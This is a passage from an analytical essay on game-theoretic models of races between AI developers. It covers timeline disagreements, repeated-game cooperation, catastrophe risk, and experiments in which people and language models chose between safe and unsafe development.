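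Simply announcing a late date won't achieve this, because every developer benefits from having a safe rival. At 20,000 rounds, a safe developer earns 1.25 per round against a safe rival and 0.84 against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer also does better against a safe rival, earning 1.16 instead of 0.94. So Alder has a reason to tell Birch that the finish is far away, whatever Alder believes or plans to do. The early dates that some AI company leaders give are harder to explain this way, since they could make rivals less careful.

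Developers can be safer when they misjudge their rivals' timelines. A developer that expects the race to last 20,000 rounds will be safe if it assumes that most of its rivals agree, even if half of them are actually rushing towards a finish they expect in 100 rounds. Many researchers in the 2023 survey made the same assumption about their peers. By the developer's own forecast, its mistake lowers its earnings by less than 1%, from 1.053 to 1.045 per round. Publishing accurate information about developers' timelines could correct the mistake and make the developer unsafe.

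Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, analyse a closely related problem of trust. Two firms keep advancing a dangerous technology until they decide to stop for good, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. In the part of their analysis that bears on trust, each firm would prefer to stop if its rival also stopped. But it can't be sure that its rival is rational, because the rival may be what game theorists call a "crazy type", which never stops. The outcome depends on how much the firms trust each other:

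- With low trust, both firms continue until disaster strikes, even if both are rational.
- With intermediate trust, either outcome is stable: the firms may stop immediately or never.
- With high trust, it is very unlikely that two rational firms will go on racing forever.

A developer that expects the race to end soon could play the same role as the crazy type, even though it is rational given its own forecast. Believing that Alder has a very different timeline is enough to make Birch fear that Alder won't slow down, even if Birch doesn't think Alder is reckless.

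Fudenberg and Koh also find that better monitoring can make matters worse before it makes them better. A firm that can quickly see that its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, the temptation to wait can make the outcome in which both firms stop at once unstable. That outcome becomes stable again once detection is fast enough.

Rivals also learn about the finish from each other's progress. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes the economist Choi's earlier model of a two-stage race in which nobody knows how hard the first stage is. When one firm completes that stage, the other learns that it is probably easier than it seemed. Similarly, a breakthrough at Alder could cut the race length Birch expects from 20,000 rounds to 7,000. That would put Birch in the near band, where reassurance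 from Alder would no longer make a difference.

But Alder may not reveal its breakthrough. In the 2016 paper's model, firms can hide a breakthrough, and they disclose it only if it comes before a certain point early in the race. If AI developers behave the same way, they could disagree about finish dates until late in the race, because the evidence that would resolve the disagreement stays secret.

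### Several rivals at once

The populations above consist of developers that race in pairs, so each one cares about the share of its possible rivals who are unsafe. In a single race with many competitors, what matters is whether even one rival is unsafe. If each of Birch's rivals has a 10% chance of expecting a near finish, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is:

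| Number of rivals | Chance that at least one expects a near finish |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |

Independent forecasts are a strong assumption. AI companies read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so their forecasts may well all be too early or all be too late. If all five rivals always shared one forecast, the chance would stay at 10%.

With more competitors, each developer is also more tempted to be the only one cutting corners. If every developer is careful, each can expect half the prize in a race between two, but only a sixth in a race between six. A developer that cuts corners while all the others are careful gets the whole prize unless it has a setback, regardless of the number of competitors.

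Suppose six developers compete for the same prize as before, in a market three times as large, so that each still earns 2 per round if all are safe. By Han and colleagues' formulas for larger groups, a developer with five safe rivals then does best by being unsafe in any race shorter than about 1.4 million rounds. Birch expects 20,000 rounds, so it would choose unsafe development even if it were certain that all its rivals would be safe.

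### A developer that is unsure of the date

Developers can also be uncertain about when the race will end. Suppose Birch sees a 10% chance that the race will last 100 rounds and a 90% chance that it will last 100,000. Its average payoff per round depends on the prize per round, which is 100 in the short race and 0.1 in the long one. The expected prize per round is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 10.09, the same as in a race certain to last 991 rounds. Birch should therefore be unsafe whatever its rival does, even though it is 90% sure that the race is in the far band.

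Even if Birch gave the short race a probability of only 1.3%, it would still be in the near band. The typical researcher in the 2023 survey saw a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence within five years, so if this result were reliable, people who think a near finish is unlikely would often have reason to act as if it were certain.

But the result depends on how the model scores success. Suppose Birch takes part in ten such races, one lasting 100 rounds and nine lasting 100,000. Averaging the ten scores gives the short race a weight of one tenth, although it takes up only about one round in 9,000. If Birch instead adds up all its prizes and divides by all the rounds, the prize is worth 0.11 per round, the same as in a single race of the average length, 90,010 rounds, so Birch should develop safely. Developers who copy whoever did best in the latest race would still act as though they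 expected 991 rounds, but a company interested in its long-run income would not.

### Payoff per round or in total

Scoring payoffs per round, which rewards finishing early, suits a company that goes straight from one race to the next. A race for AGI might happen only once, in which case a developer would care more about its total earnings. An unsafe developer ends the race after W/1.5 rounds, so Alder's expected totals are:

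| Alder's choice | Birch is safe | Birch is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5B + W | 0.56W |
| Unsafe | 0.4B + 0.576W | 0.2B + 0.528W |

Against a safe rival, unsafe development now earns less on average than safe development, however long the race. Alder would trade half the prize for a 40% chance of all of it, and would collect market income for fewer rounds. Even if that income continued at the same rate until a careful developer would have finished, Alder would still earn less by being unsafe.

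So the near band disappears, and Alder's best choice in even the shortest race depends on what it expects Birch to do. The band returns if the setback risk is below 0.5, because a developer that cuts corners then has a better than even chance of keeping the whole prize. It can also return in a larger group. With six developers and the larger market described above, cutting corners against five careful rivals is the better choice in races of up to about 7,000 rounds.

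The boundary of the far band stays at 62,500 rounds. When Alder's rival is unsafe, the race ends at the same time whatever Alder does, so dividing by the number of rounds doesn't change the comparison.

A developer that expects a shorter race is still easier to tip. On total payoffs, the tipping point is 34% for a developer that expects 100 rounds and 87% for one that expects 20,000. Both figures are higher than before, so universal unsafe development is no longer inevitable when the population is split evenly between these two expectations. Everyone could be safe, everyone could be unsafe, or only those who expect 100 rounds could be unsafe, and each outcome would be stable. Developers who expect a near finish can still set off unsafe development, but only if they start out distrusting their rivals.

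Using total payoffs also reverses the result for Birch, the uncertain developer. Total payoffs depend on the average length of the race, 90,010 rounds, which puts Birch in the far band, where it should be safe. The results differ because the mistake that loses more per round loses less in total. If Birch is safe while its rival is unsafe and the race lasts 100 rounds, it loses about 30 per round, or 2,000 in total. If Birch is unsafe while its rival is safe and the race lasts 100,000 rounds, it loses only 0.13 per round, but more than 43,000 in total.

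Scoring developers by total payoffs also changes the three zones for short races in which everyone expects the same finish date. Two safe developers then always do better than two unsafe ones, because they share the same prize without any danger of losing it, so the innovation zone disappears. Being safe is risk-dominant when the risk is above 0.67, instead of 0.78, and the dilemma zone covers every risk below 0.67.

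Economists usually combine the two methods by adding up total payoffs but giving less weight to later ones. In *Distributional Competition* (2026), for example, the prize in a patent race loses value at a constant rate until somebody wins it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also discounts firms' future profits.

Discounting gives Alder a reason to hurry again, but mainly in longer races. Being careful makes the race 50% longer, which delays Alder's share of the prize. Ignoring market income, cutting corners against a safe rival benefits Alder only if the extra wait would reduce the prize's value by more than a fifth. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the extra wait would have to be about 2.3 years, so the race would have to take careful developers at least seven years. If Alder expects to finish in two years, impatience alone doesn't justify skipping the safety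 work. Alder would need another reason, such as believing that Birch is about to skip its own.

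## Races whose end nobody can date: theory and experiments

In most of the calculations so far, a developer chooses between safe and unsafe development once, for a whole race. But competitors can watch each other and change their choices. Game theorists study this with *repeated games*, in which the same players face the same choice round after round. Whether threats of retaliation can keep both players developing safely depends on what they know about the final round.

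### Why a known last round is a problem

This game is the prisoner's dilemma that Alder and Birch faced earlier, with 1 subtracted from every payoff. Each developer gets R = 3 if both are safe in a round and P = 1 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, it gets T = 5 and its safe rival loses 1.

Suppose Alder and Birch both know that there will be exactly ten rounds. In round ten, neither has future rounds to protect, so both are unsafe. Since both can foresee this, nothing they do in round nine will change round ten, and they have no reason to be safe in round nine either. The same reasoning, called *backward induction*, applies to round eight and so on back to the first round. Alder and Birch earn 10 points each, instead of the 30 each would have earned by being safe throughout.

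A longer race doesn't help. The game theorist Abraham Neyman points out in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* that with any fixed, known length, every equilibrium has both players defecting in every round. (An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone.)

People don't usually play this way. In the experiments reviewed in *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024), they often cooperate for much of the game and stop shortly before the end. Cooperation breaks down earlier among people who have played similar games before, perhaps because they have learned a few steps of the induction.

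### How a chance of another round helps

Now suppose that each round is followed by another with probability δ. Each developer starts out safe but threatens to be unsafe for the rest of the race if its rival is ever unsafe.

If both stay safe, each earns R in every round, which adds up to R/(1 − δ) on average. A developer that is unsafe now gets T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Staying safe is at least as good when:

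δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

This condition is easy to meet, because a race with a continuation probability of 0.5 lasts two rounds on average. A round is the time a rival needs to notice unsafe development and respond. If Alder expects the race to end in about two years and Birch would notice and respond within a month, the chance of another round is 23/24, or about 0.96. If Birch would take a year, the chance is 0.5. On this condition alone, even a developer that expects the race to end soon could have good reason to stay safe.

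The race must also have no known maximum length. If both developers know that it can't last beyond round 100, they can start the backward induction there, even if the race could end at random before then.

### Two players, two estimates

Suppose Alder puts the chance of another round at 0.4 and Birch puts it at 0.9, so Alder expects 1.7 rounds on average and Birch expects 10. Birch's threat of permanent retaliation doesn't deter Alder, which expects to earn 5 points if both stay safe and 5.7 if it is unsafe from the start. Birch can't make a harsher threat, so no threat will keep both developers safe in every round. If Birch knows Alder's estimate, it does best by also being unsafe from the first round, although by its own estimate each could have earned 30 points if both had stayed safe.

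Whether both developers can stay safe therefore depends on the lower of their two estimates. Disagreement alone does no harm. Developers with estimates of 0.6 and 0.99 expect races of 2.5 and 100 rounds, but both can stay safe because both estimates are above the threshold.

Birch may not know Alder's estimate. Suppose each developer either starts out safe and threatens retaliation, or is unsafe throughout. The table shows how likely Birch must think it is that Alder will start out safe before Birch should do the same:

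| Birch's estimate of δ | Average rounds Birch expects | Required chance that Alder starts out safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1% |

A developer that expects many rounds can risk trusting a doubtful rival, because if that trust is a mistake, it loses only 2 points in the first round. When developers had to choose once for the whole race, those in the middle of the three bands of belief kept losing points from the same mistake until the end.

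### When the end is not common knowledge

Backward induction requires more than two players who both know when the game ends. The date must also be common knowledge between them.

*Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke, 2012) presents a game in which the players lack common knowledge of when it will end. One player receives the true number of rounds and the other receives a number five lower. A player whose number is 15 knows that the game will last either 15 or 20 rounds. If it lasts 20, the other player's number is 20, and that player can't rule out 25. A player with 25 couldn't rule out 30, and so on. Both players know that the game will end, and each knows that the other knows, but they have no commonly known final round from which to reason backwards.

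Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games When the Number of Stages is not Commonly Known*, proved that an exponentially small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds can be enough for players to cooperate in equilibrium in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. In other games too, such a departure makes possible almost any average payoffs the game allows, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure alone.

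Neyman makes the departure small in three ways:

- The players always know the number of rounds to within a fixed margin.
- They nearly always know it exactly, and each knows that the other knows, through many levels of such knowledge (though not infinitely many).
- The number of rounds deviates from its average by an exponentially small amount.

In 1987, the economist Larry Samuelson showed that well-informed players could cooperate when each had some private information about the number of rounds. Earlier explanations of such cooperation had required players not to know the number at all.

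These results show only that cooperation is possible. If Alder expects Birch to be unsafe in every round, Alder's best reply is still to be unsafe, so mutual unsafe development remains an equilibrium.

Salmi's simpler example resembles a race in which each developer knows only its own schedule. Two partners work together until one of them leaves, and each privately knows the latest date it will leave. A partner who must leave after the next round still cooperates in this one, because the other partner probably plans to stay longer and will cooperate next round if it sees cooperation now. The first partner then defects in its final round. If the two dates are independent, cooperation requires the same chance of another round as it would if neither partner knew its own date.

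Cooperation is harder when both partners are likely to have the same date, because each then expects the other to defect at the same time. With payoffs like Alder and Birch's, the simple threat fails once the chance of identical dates reaches one in three. Salmi shows that partners can still cooperate for a long time if they begin to defect at random as their dates approach. This works for almost any chance of identical dates short of certainty, if the game is likely to be long enough.

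Taken alone, these results are encouraging for AI. The end date of a race is not common knowledge, so developers who expect somewhat different dates could cooperate even where a shared, exact date would prevent it.

### Why a prize for winning weakens the analogy

In Salmi's model, neither partner gains by being ahead when the game ends. In a race, the leader gets the prize.

Suppose Alder and Birch play the same rounds as before, but whoever has made more progress at the end also receives a prize B, which they split if they are level. A player moves 1.5 steps in an unsafe round and 1 step in a safe one, and for now there are no accidents. If Alder is unsafe once, it immediately gains 2 points and a half-step lead. Birch then retaliates by being unsafe in every later round, but both now move at the same speed, so Alder stays half a step ahead and gets the whole prize instead of half.

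Retaliation costs Alder 2 points in each later round. If L is the average number of rounds, staying safe is worthwhile only if 2(L − 1) ≥ 2 + B/2, which gives:

L ≥ 2 + B/4

Without a prize, the race must last only two rounds on average, compared with 27 for a prize of 100 and about 2,500 for a prize of 10,000. The threat becomes too weak because the advantage from one unsafe round is permanent.

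Retaliation may not be a punishment. In the worked example based on Han and colleagues' model, two unsafe developers each earn 1.98 per round, while two safe ones each earn 1. Carrying out a threat to develop unsafely in every later round would therefore raise both developers' income per round. The formula for δ gives a threshold above 1, which no probability can reach. Only the risk of a setback makes mutual unsafe development unattractive.

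The race model allows for a random end. Han describes W, the number of rounds, as an average. After each round, another is needed with probability ω, so W = 1/(1 − ω). An expected length of 100 rounds corresponds to an ω of 0.99, and 100,000 rounds to 0.99999. Both are far above the 0.5 that cooperation requires in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The best choices in these two races differ mainly because the longer one spreads the prize over many more rounds.

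### Experiments with uncertain deadlines

Not knowing which round is the last has mixed effects on cooperation. Bruttel studied a prisoner's dilemma in which players could choose not to know how long the game would last. Pairs who didn't know avoided the usual drop in cooperation near the end, but their cooperation declined faster in the middle of the game, especially when players didn't know that the other had also wanted not to know.

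*Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020) tested how people behave when the deadline for preventing a shared disaster is uncertain. Students in Brussels played in groups of six, and each received 40 units of money. In every round, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reached 120 units in time, the players kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they had a 90% chance of losing it all.

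Every group knew that the game would last ten rounds on average, but the certainty varied:

| Version | Groups | When the game ended | Contributions per round needed to be sure of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 12 | After round 10 | 12 |
| Low uncertainty | 14 | From round 8, a one-in-three chance after each round | 15 |
| High uncertainty | 15 | From round 6, a one-in-five chance after each round | 20 |

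The last column follows from the rules. For example, a highly uncertain game could end after six rounds, and 120 divided by six is 20.

The less certain the deadline was, the more groups contributed in the first five rounds, whether or not they reached the target. Two thirds of the groups with a known deadline succeeded, and the rate was similar under low uncertainty but lower under high uncertainty. With so few groups, the difference is weak evidence that uncertainty caused more failures. Such an effect would be unsurprising, since a group that contributed a steady 12 units per round would have missed the target in 59% of highly uncertain games.

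Contributions also became more unequal under uncertainty, with more people in the successful groups giving either more or less than the fair share of 20 units per player. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that people may have planned for different numbers of rounds, some below the average of ten and some above it, even though they all received the same information about when the game would end.

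When the deadline was uncertain, players in successful groups also gave more after the others had given more. With a known deadline, their contributions didn't depend significantly on what the others had just done.

In this game, the way to prepare for an early end was to pay for protection sooner, and nobody could win by getting ahead of the others. In a race with a large prize, a developer that fears an early end can prepare by moving faster, so the early payments don't mean that uncertainty would make AI developers more careful. The greater inequality and the stronger reactions to other players seem more likely to occur in AI races too.

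### People in an AI race

Players also faced an uncertain end in Fernández Domingos and Han's AI-race experiment. The researchers recruited 471 people online and matched them in pairs, and 340 finished. From the fifth round on, each race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. Unsafe choices increased a player's risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% for someone who was unsafe in every round. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which cost them everything they had earned in the race.

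The table compares average earnings under two simple strategies with what people did from the second round on:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Share of choices that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who were always unsafe would earn about an eighth as much as two safe players, but people were still unsafe more than half the time.

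Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would make fewer unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that their attitude to risk, measured by a separate gambling task, would influence how often they chose unsafely. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added a condition with a maximum risk of 10% after seeing that many people started with unsafe choices and then responded to their opponent. Unsafe choices were significantly more common in that condition than in the other two.

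In a search for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people, the clearest was that players reacted to their opponent's last move. Among players who had been safe in the previous round, the odds of being unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had been unsafe in that round. But in a second analysis, which allowed each pair to have its own general level of unsafe play, this fell to about 1.3 times and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent reaction may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

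The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This association was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When the player had just been unsafe, a larger lead went with slightly more unsafe play. The results also can't establish cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything both players did before it.

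At the highest risk level, a player can earn more by losing on purpose. Against an opponent who is always unsafe, a player who is safe in the first round and unsafe afterwards finishes half a step behind. That player loses the prize but can't suffer a setback, and so earns about 17 units. Being unsafe from the start earns 27 units when the maximum risk is 60%, but only 7 when it is 90%. A real developer that cuts corners, however, could have an accident without being in the lead.

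### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. Each model played against copies of itself. These are the shares of unsafe choices for people and for the five models with published rates at each risk level (the human figures leave out the first round):

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
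|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The other two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were unsafe in 33% and 22% of the first five rounds. Opus 5 was unsafe in nearly every round at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its choices fit what two players would earn from each strategy much better than people's choices did, though this doesn't show that the model calculated the payoffs.

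GPT-5.4 nano made unsafe choices about as often as people did, but its choices depended little on its opponent's last move. In a statistical model that predicted each choice from five facts about the race, the opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4 nano. Sonnet 5 was closest to people on this measure, at 51%.

People also varied more than the two Claude models. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns. People's games included all eleven, while the models' games fell almost entirely into two, both of which began with each side being safe. Part of this difference comes from the comparison itself, since 340 different people are likely to vary more than one model run many times with the same instructions.

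The models' choices also depended heavily on their instructions. Pham and colleagues gave models descriptions of an executive's attitude to risk. Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious, depending on the model. A company that used such models to make decisions could therefore change how the models race by rewording a few sentences. Among people, a measured taste for gambling had almost no relation to unsafe play.

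It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that wasn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race from its history only 37% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Larger models may do better, but if a model gets the state of the race wrong, an unsafe choice is poor evidence about its strategy.

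### An experiment on rivals who expect different ends

In the 2026 experiment with people, both players read the same instructions, which said that from the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when rivals expect the race to end at different times. It also can't show the effect of an uncertain end, because every race had the same ending rule.

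A test of disagreement could use the payoffs from the beginning of this section with a prize of 20 units. By the formula above, staying safe can be worthwhile only if a player expects at least seven rounds. The researchers would choose at random between two ending rules, one with races averaging 4 rounds and the other with races averaging 20, and keep the choice secret. They would then show each player the lengths of two past races played under the chosen rule.

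Since the lengths vary by chance, two players could see very different examples and honestly disagree. If everyone drew the correct conclusions from their examples, then in about a quarter of randomly matched pairs, one player would forecast fewer than seven rounds and the other more than seven. Before the race, each player would forecast its length and earn money for accuracy. The researchers would then show some players their rival's forecast and leave others to guess it.

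The theory predicts that players who expect four rounds will be unsafe whatever they learn about their rival. For players who expect 20 rounds, starting out safe is the better choice if they think their rival is at least 32% likely to do the same. These players should usually be safe against a rival who also expects 20 rounds, and unsafe against one who expects four. If they don't know the rival's forecast, their choice would show how much they trust a stranger to be safe.

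First-round choices would be the best measure, because neither player has yet reacted to the other. About 90 players per condition would usually be enough to detect a rise in unsafe choices from 50% to 70%.

The researchers should also ask players for a second forecast after showing them what their rival expects. A player who learns that a rival expects four rounds might start taking unsafe actions because the rival is likely to cut corners, or because the rival may be right about when the race will end. Only players who keep their original forecast and still change their behaviour would show the effect of disagreement itself.

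## When a near finish also carries a risk of catastrophe

In the races described so far, a careless developer can lose at most what it has earned in the race. Many people who expect powerful AI soon also think it could cause a disaster that harms everyone, including careful developers. For them, a near finish might be a reason to slow down.

### Four premises

The claim that a nearer finish leads to more corner-cutting rests on four premises, each of which can be false: the prize is large, speed decides who wins it, skipping safety work increases speed, and the harm from an accident would be smaller than the value of the prize.

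How much the winner would gain is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews the argument that the first country with superintelligence could dominate the world, for example by finding and destroying a rival's nuclear submarines. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence.

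Speed matters less if followers get the same technology immediately. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three companies during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose if they decided together. Real companies, however, publish late and keep some research private.

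Skipping safety research may also save little time. In the same model, the companies use 50% of their computing power to make AI more capable and 5% for safety research, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. By the paper's formula, a company that moved the whole 5% into capability research would finish only about two weeks sooner. A six-month review before release, by contrast, delays the company directly.

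An invented scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe shows how speed can be more dangerous than a small safety budget. Making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the chance to 54%, while a shared slower pace that stretches the takeoff to 69 months lowers it to 4%.

The fourth premise holds automatically when a developer that has an accident loses only its earnings from the race, but the losses from a catastrophe can be far larger than any prize.

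### The same date but different estimates of danger

Suppose Alder and Birch both expect their race to end in two years. The winner gets a prize worth 100, and each would lose 300 in a catastrophe. Safe development never causes a catastrophe. If only one developer is unsafe, it wins the race unless its AI causes a catastrophe. If both are unsafe, each has an even chance of winning, and either one's AI could cause a catastrophe.

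They disagree only about the danger. Alder thinks an unsafe developer has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and Birch thinks the chance is 20%. Each developer expects these payoffs for itself:

| Choices | Alder's payoff (5% risk) | Birch's payoff (20% risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 50 | 50 |
| Only the rival unsafe | −15 | −60 |
| Only this developer unsafe | 80 | 20 |
| Both unsafe | 16 | −76 |

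Alder does better by being unsafe and Birch does better by being safe, whatever the other does. They make opposite choices even though they agree about the date, the prize and how bad a catastrophe would be.

Fear of a catastrophe gives a developer a reason to stay safe only if staying safe makes the catastrophe less likely. Birch's choice therefore depends on the assumption that a second unsafe developer adds to the risk. If only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, perhaps because the loser gives up, two unsafe developers are no more dangerous than one. Birch's payoff when both are unsafe then rises from −76 to −20, which is better than the −60 it gets by staying safe alone. Birch would choose to be unsafe too, even though it still thinks the risk is 20%.

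Disagreement on this scale is realistic. Roussel and colleagues note that in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 38% to 51% of researchers, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. In this example, once the risk reaches 12.5%, unsafe development is no longer the best reply to a safe rival, so researchers' estimates could easily fall on both sides of that point. However, the survey questions were about AI in general, not one careless developer.

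### Hostility and information

Developers can also choose how careful to be, not only whether to be safe or unsafe. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013 technical report, 2016 journal article), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman study teams that give up some safety to finish first. They find that more teams, more hostility between them and, more surprisingly, more information about their capabilities can each make a disaster more likely.

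In a version with two teams, each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster. The winner is the team with the larger value of capability minus safety level. If the winner's AI causes a disaster, both teams score 0. Otherwise the winner scores 1, and the loser scores 0 if the teams are bitter enemies or 0.5 if they are moderately hostile.

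Suppose both teams know that Alder's capability is 0.3 higher than Birch's. If they are bitter enemies, the highest safety level Alder can choose and still be sure of winning is 0.3. If it chose 0.5, Birch could win by choosing a level just under 0.2, and would prefer an almost 20% chance of success to letting Alder win. If they are moderately hostile, Alder can choose 0.6. Birch would have to go below 0.3 to win, and it expects 0.3 from letting Alder win (a 0.6 chance of avoiding disaster times the 0.5 it values Alder's success at). Less hostility therefore cuts the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%, with no change in either team's capability.

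To see the effect of information, suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The average chance of disaster in the two-team version is then:

| What the teams know | Bitter enemies | Moderately hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

The race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, because they can't tell whether they need to hurry. But once moderately hostile teams know their own capability, learning the rival's makes a disaster less likely, because a team with a comfortable lead can see that it has room to be careful.

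Governments are probably closest to the middle row, since they know their own programmes better than their rivals'. In a model of international technology races published in 2024, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager examine how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The table suggests that the effect of a leak or an inspection depends on what each side already knew and how hostile they are.

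In the two-team version, which has no finish date, a rival close behind creates the pressure that a near finish creates in other models. This version also assumes that both teams agree on how far safety work reduces the risk. Suppose Birch, which is moderately hostile, thinks every risk of disaster is half as large as Alder thinks it is. Birch would then try to win whenever it could. Alder could again sustain a safety level of only 0.3, so the disagreement about danger would raise the risk as much as bitter hostility did.

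### Acting first when both would gain from waiting

Safety also depends on how long developers wait, because research takes time. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries that can each deploy AGI. The chance that it is safe is:

π = 1 − e^(−λτ)

Here τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how quickly that research succeeds. The first country to deploy pays a cost I and gets a value V if the AGI is safe, while the other gets nothing. If it is unsafe, each country loses D. Their expected payoffs are:

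- **Leader**: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- **Follower**: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same for both countries, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. But deploying AGI is worthwhile in itself only if πV is greater than I + (1 − π)D. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", and it is larger when the catastrophe would be worse. In this region, a country deploys AGI at an expected loss because it expects its rival to deploy if it doesn't.

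Suppose that V is 100, I is 10, D is 200 and λ is 0.5 per year. The payoffs are then:

| | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the AGI is safe | 39% | 92% |
| Leader's payoff | −92 | 65 |
| Follower's payoff | −121 | −16 |

If both countries waited five years and tossed a coin to decide who deployed, each would have an expected payoff of about 24. But after one year, a country that believes its rival will deploy immediately would rather lead, with an expected payoff of −92, than follow, with an expected payoff of −121.

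An informal plan to wait five years would also fail. If Alder expects Birch to deploy after five years, Alder gains by deploying slightly earlier, so Birch gains by deploying earlier still. Tan compares leading and following at a single moment and leaves the best timing to future research. With these payoffs, the countries would keep choosing earlier dates until πV equals I, at about eleven weeks, when the AGI has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe.

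Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. The more destructive a nuclear war would be, the less attractive a first strike becomes. In Tan's AGI race, holding back offers no protection because the rival deploys anyway.

Abraham and colleagues found that a large enough shared risk can make mutual restraint stable. Tan attributes the difference between their result and Tan's own to timing. In Abraham and colleagues' model, countries choose whether to race before the race begins, while in Tan's they are already racing. The results also differ because the follower in Tan's model can do nothing to prevent the catastrophe.

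Tan's main result assumes that both countries are ready to deploy and agree about the prize and the chance of safety. They don't need to agree about how bad a catastrophe would be, since that cancels out in each country's calculation. The result can change if they disagree about when AGI will arrive. Suppose Birch thinks AGI is still years away and isn't preparing to deploy it. If Alder knows this, it can spend the time on safety research, but if it only hears this and suspects a bluff, it may still deploy early.

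### When rivals can see each other slow down

In Tan's model, the race ends when a firm deploys AGI, so its rival can't respond. A rival can respond in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, the model described earlier in which two firms each decide when to stop for good. The danger depends on the more advanced firm's technology, and the risk ends once both firms have stopped. The paper's results on trust build on a simpler case in which both firms are known to be rational and each sees immediately when the other stops.

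A risk of catastrophe near the finish limits how far the race can go. Beyond some point, the extra profit from advancing no longer justifies the extra danger, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

Racing up to the limit can still be dangerous. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm whose rival never started would stop after 1.9 units of time, while two competing firms can continue for 3.5. By the example's formulas, this raises the chance of disaster before stopping from 44% to 78%. If firms take too long to notice that a rival has stopped, there can also be an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

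This limit depends on Alder and Birch agreeing about the danger. In the same example, suppose Alder stops after 3.5 units of time but Birch thinks the danger is half as great. Birch would continue alone until about 4.4, so Alder could no longer count on Birch to stop when it does.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster is possible only while the most capable AI is ahead of it. Firms can *race* at full speed or *pace* themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does.

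Suppose a year of racing raises a firm's own profits by 35% and lowers its rival's by 14%. Safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm, and firms discount future profits at 20% a year. If the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, their formulas give these results for two firms that start level with safety research:

| Disaster rate while AI is ahead of safety research | What can be stable |
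|---|---|
| Below 7.5% a year | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 7.5% to 15% a year | Either |
| Above 15% a year | Pacing, but not always racing |

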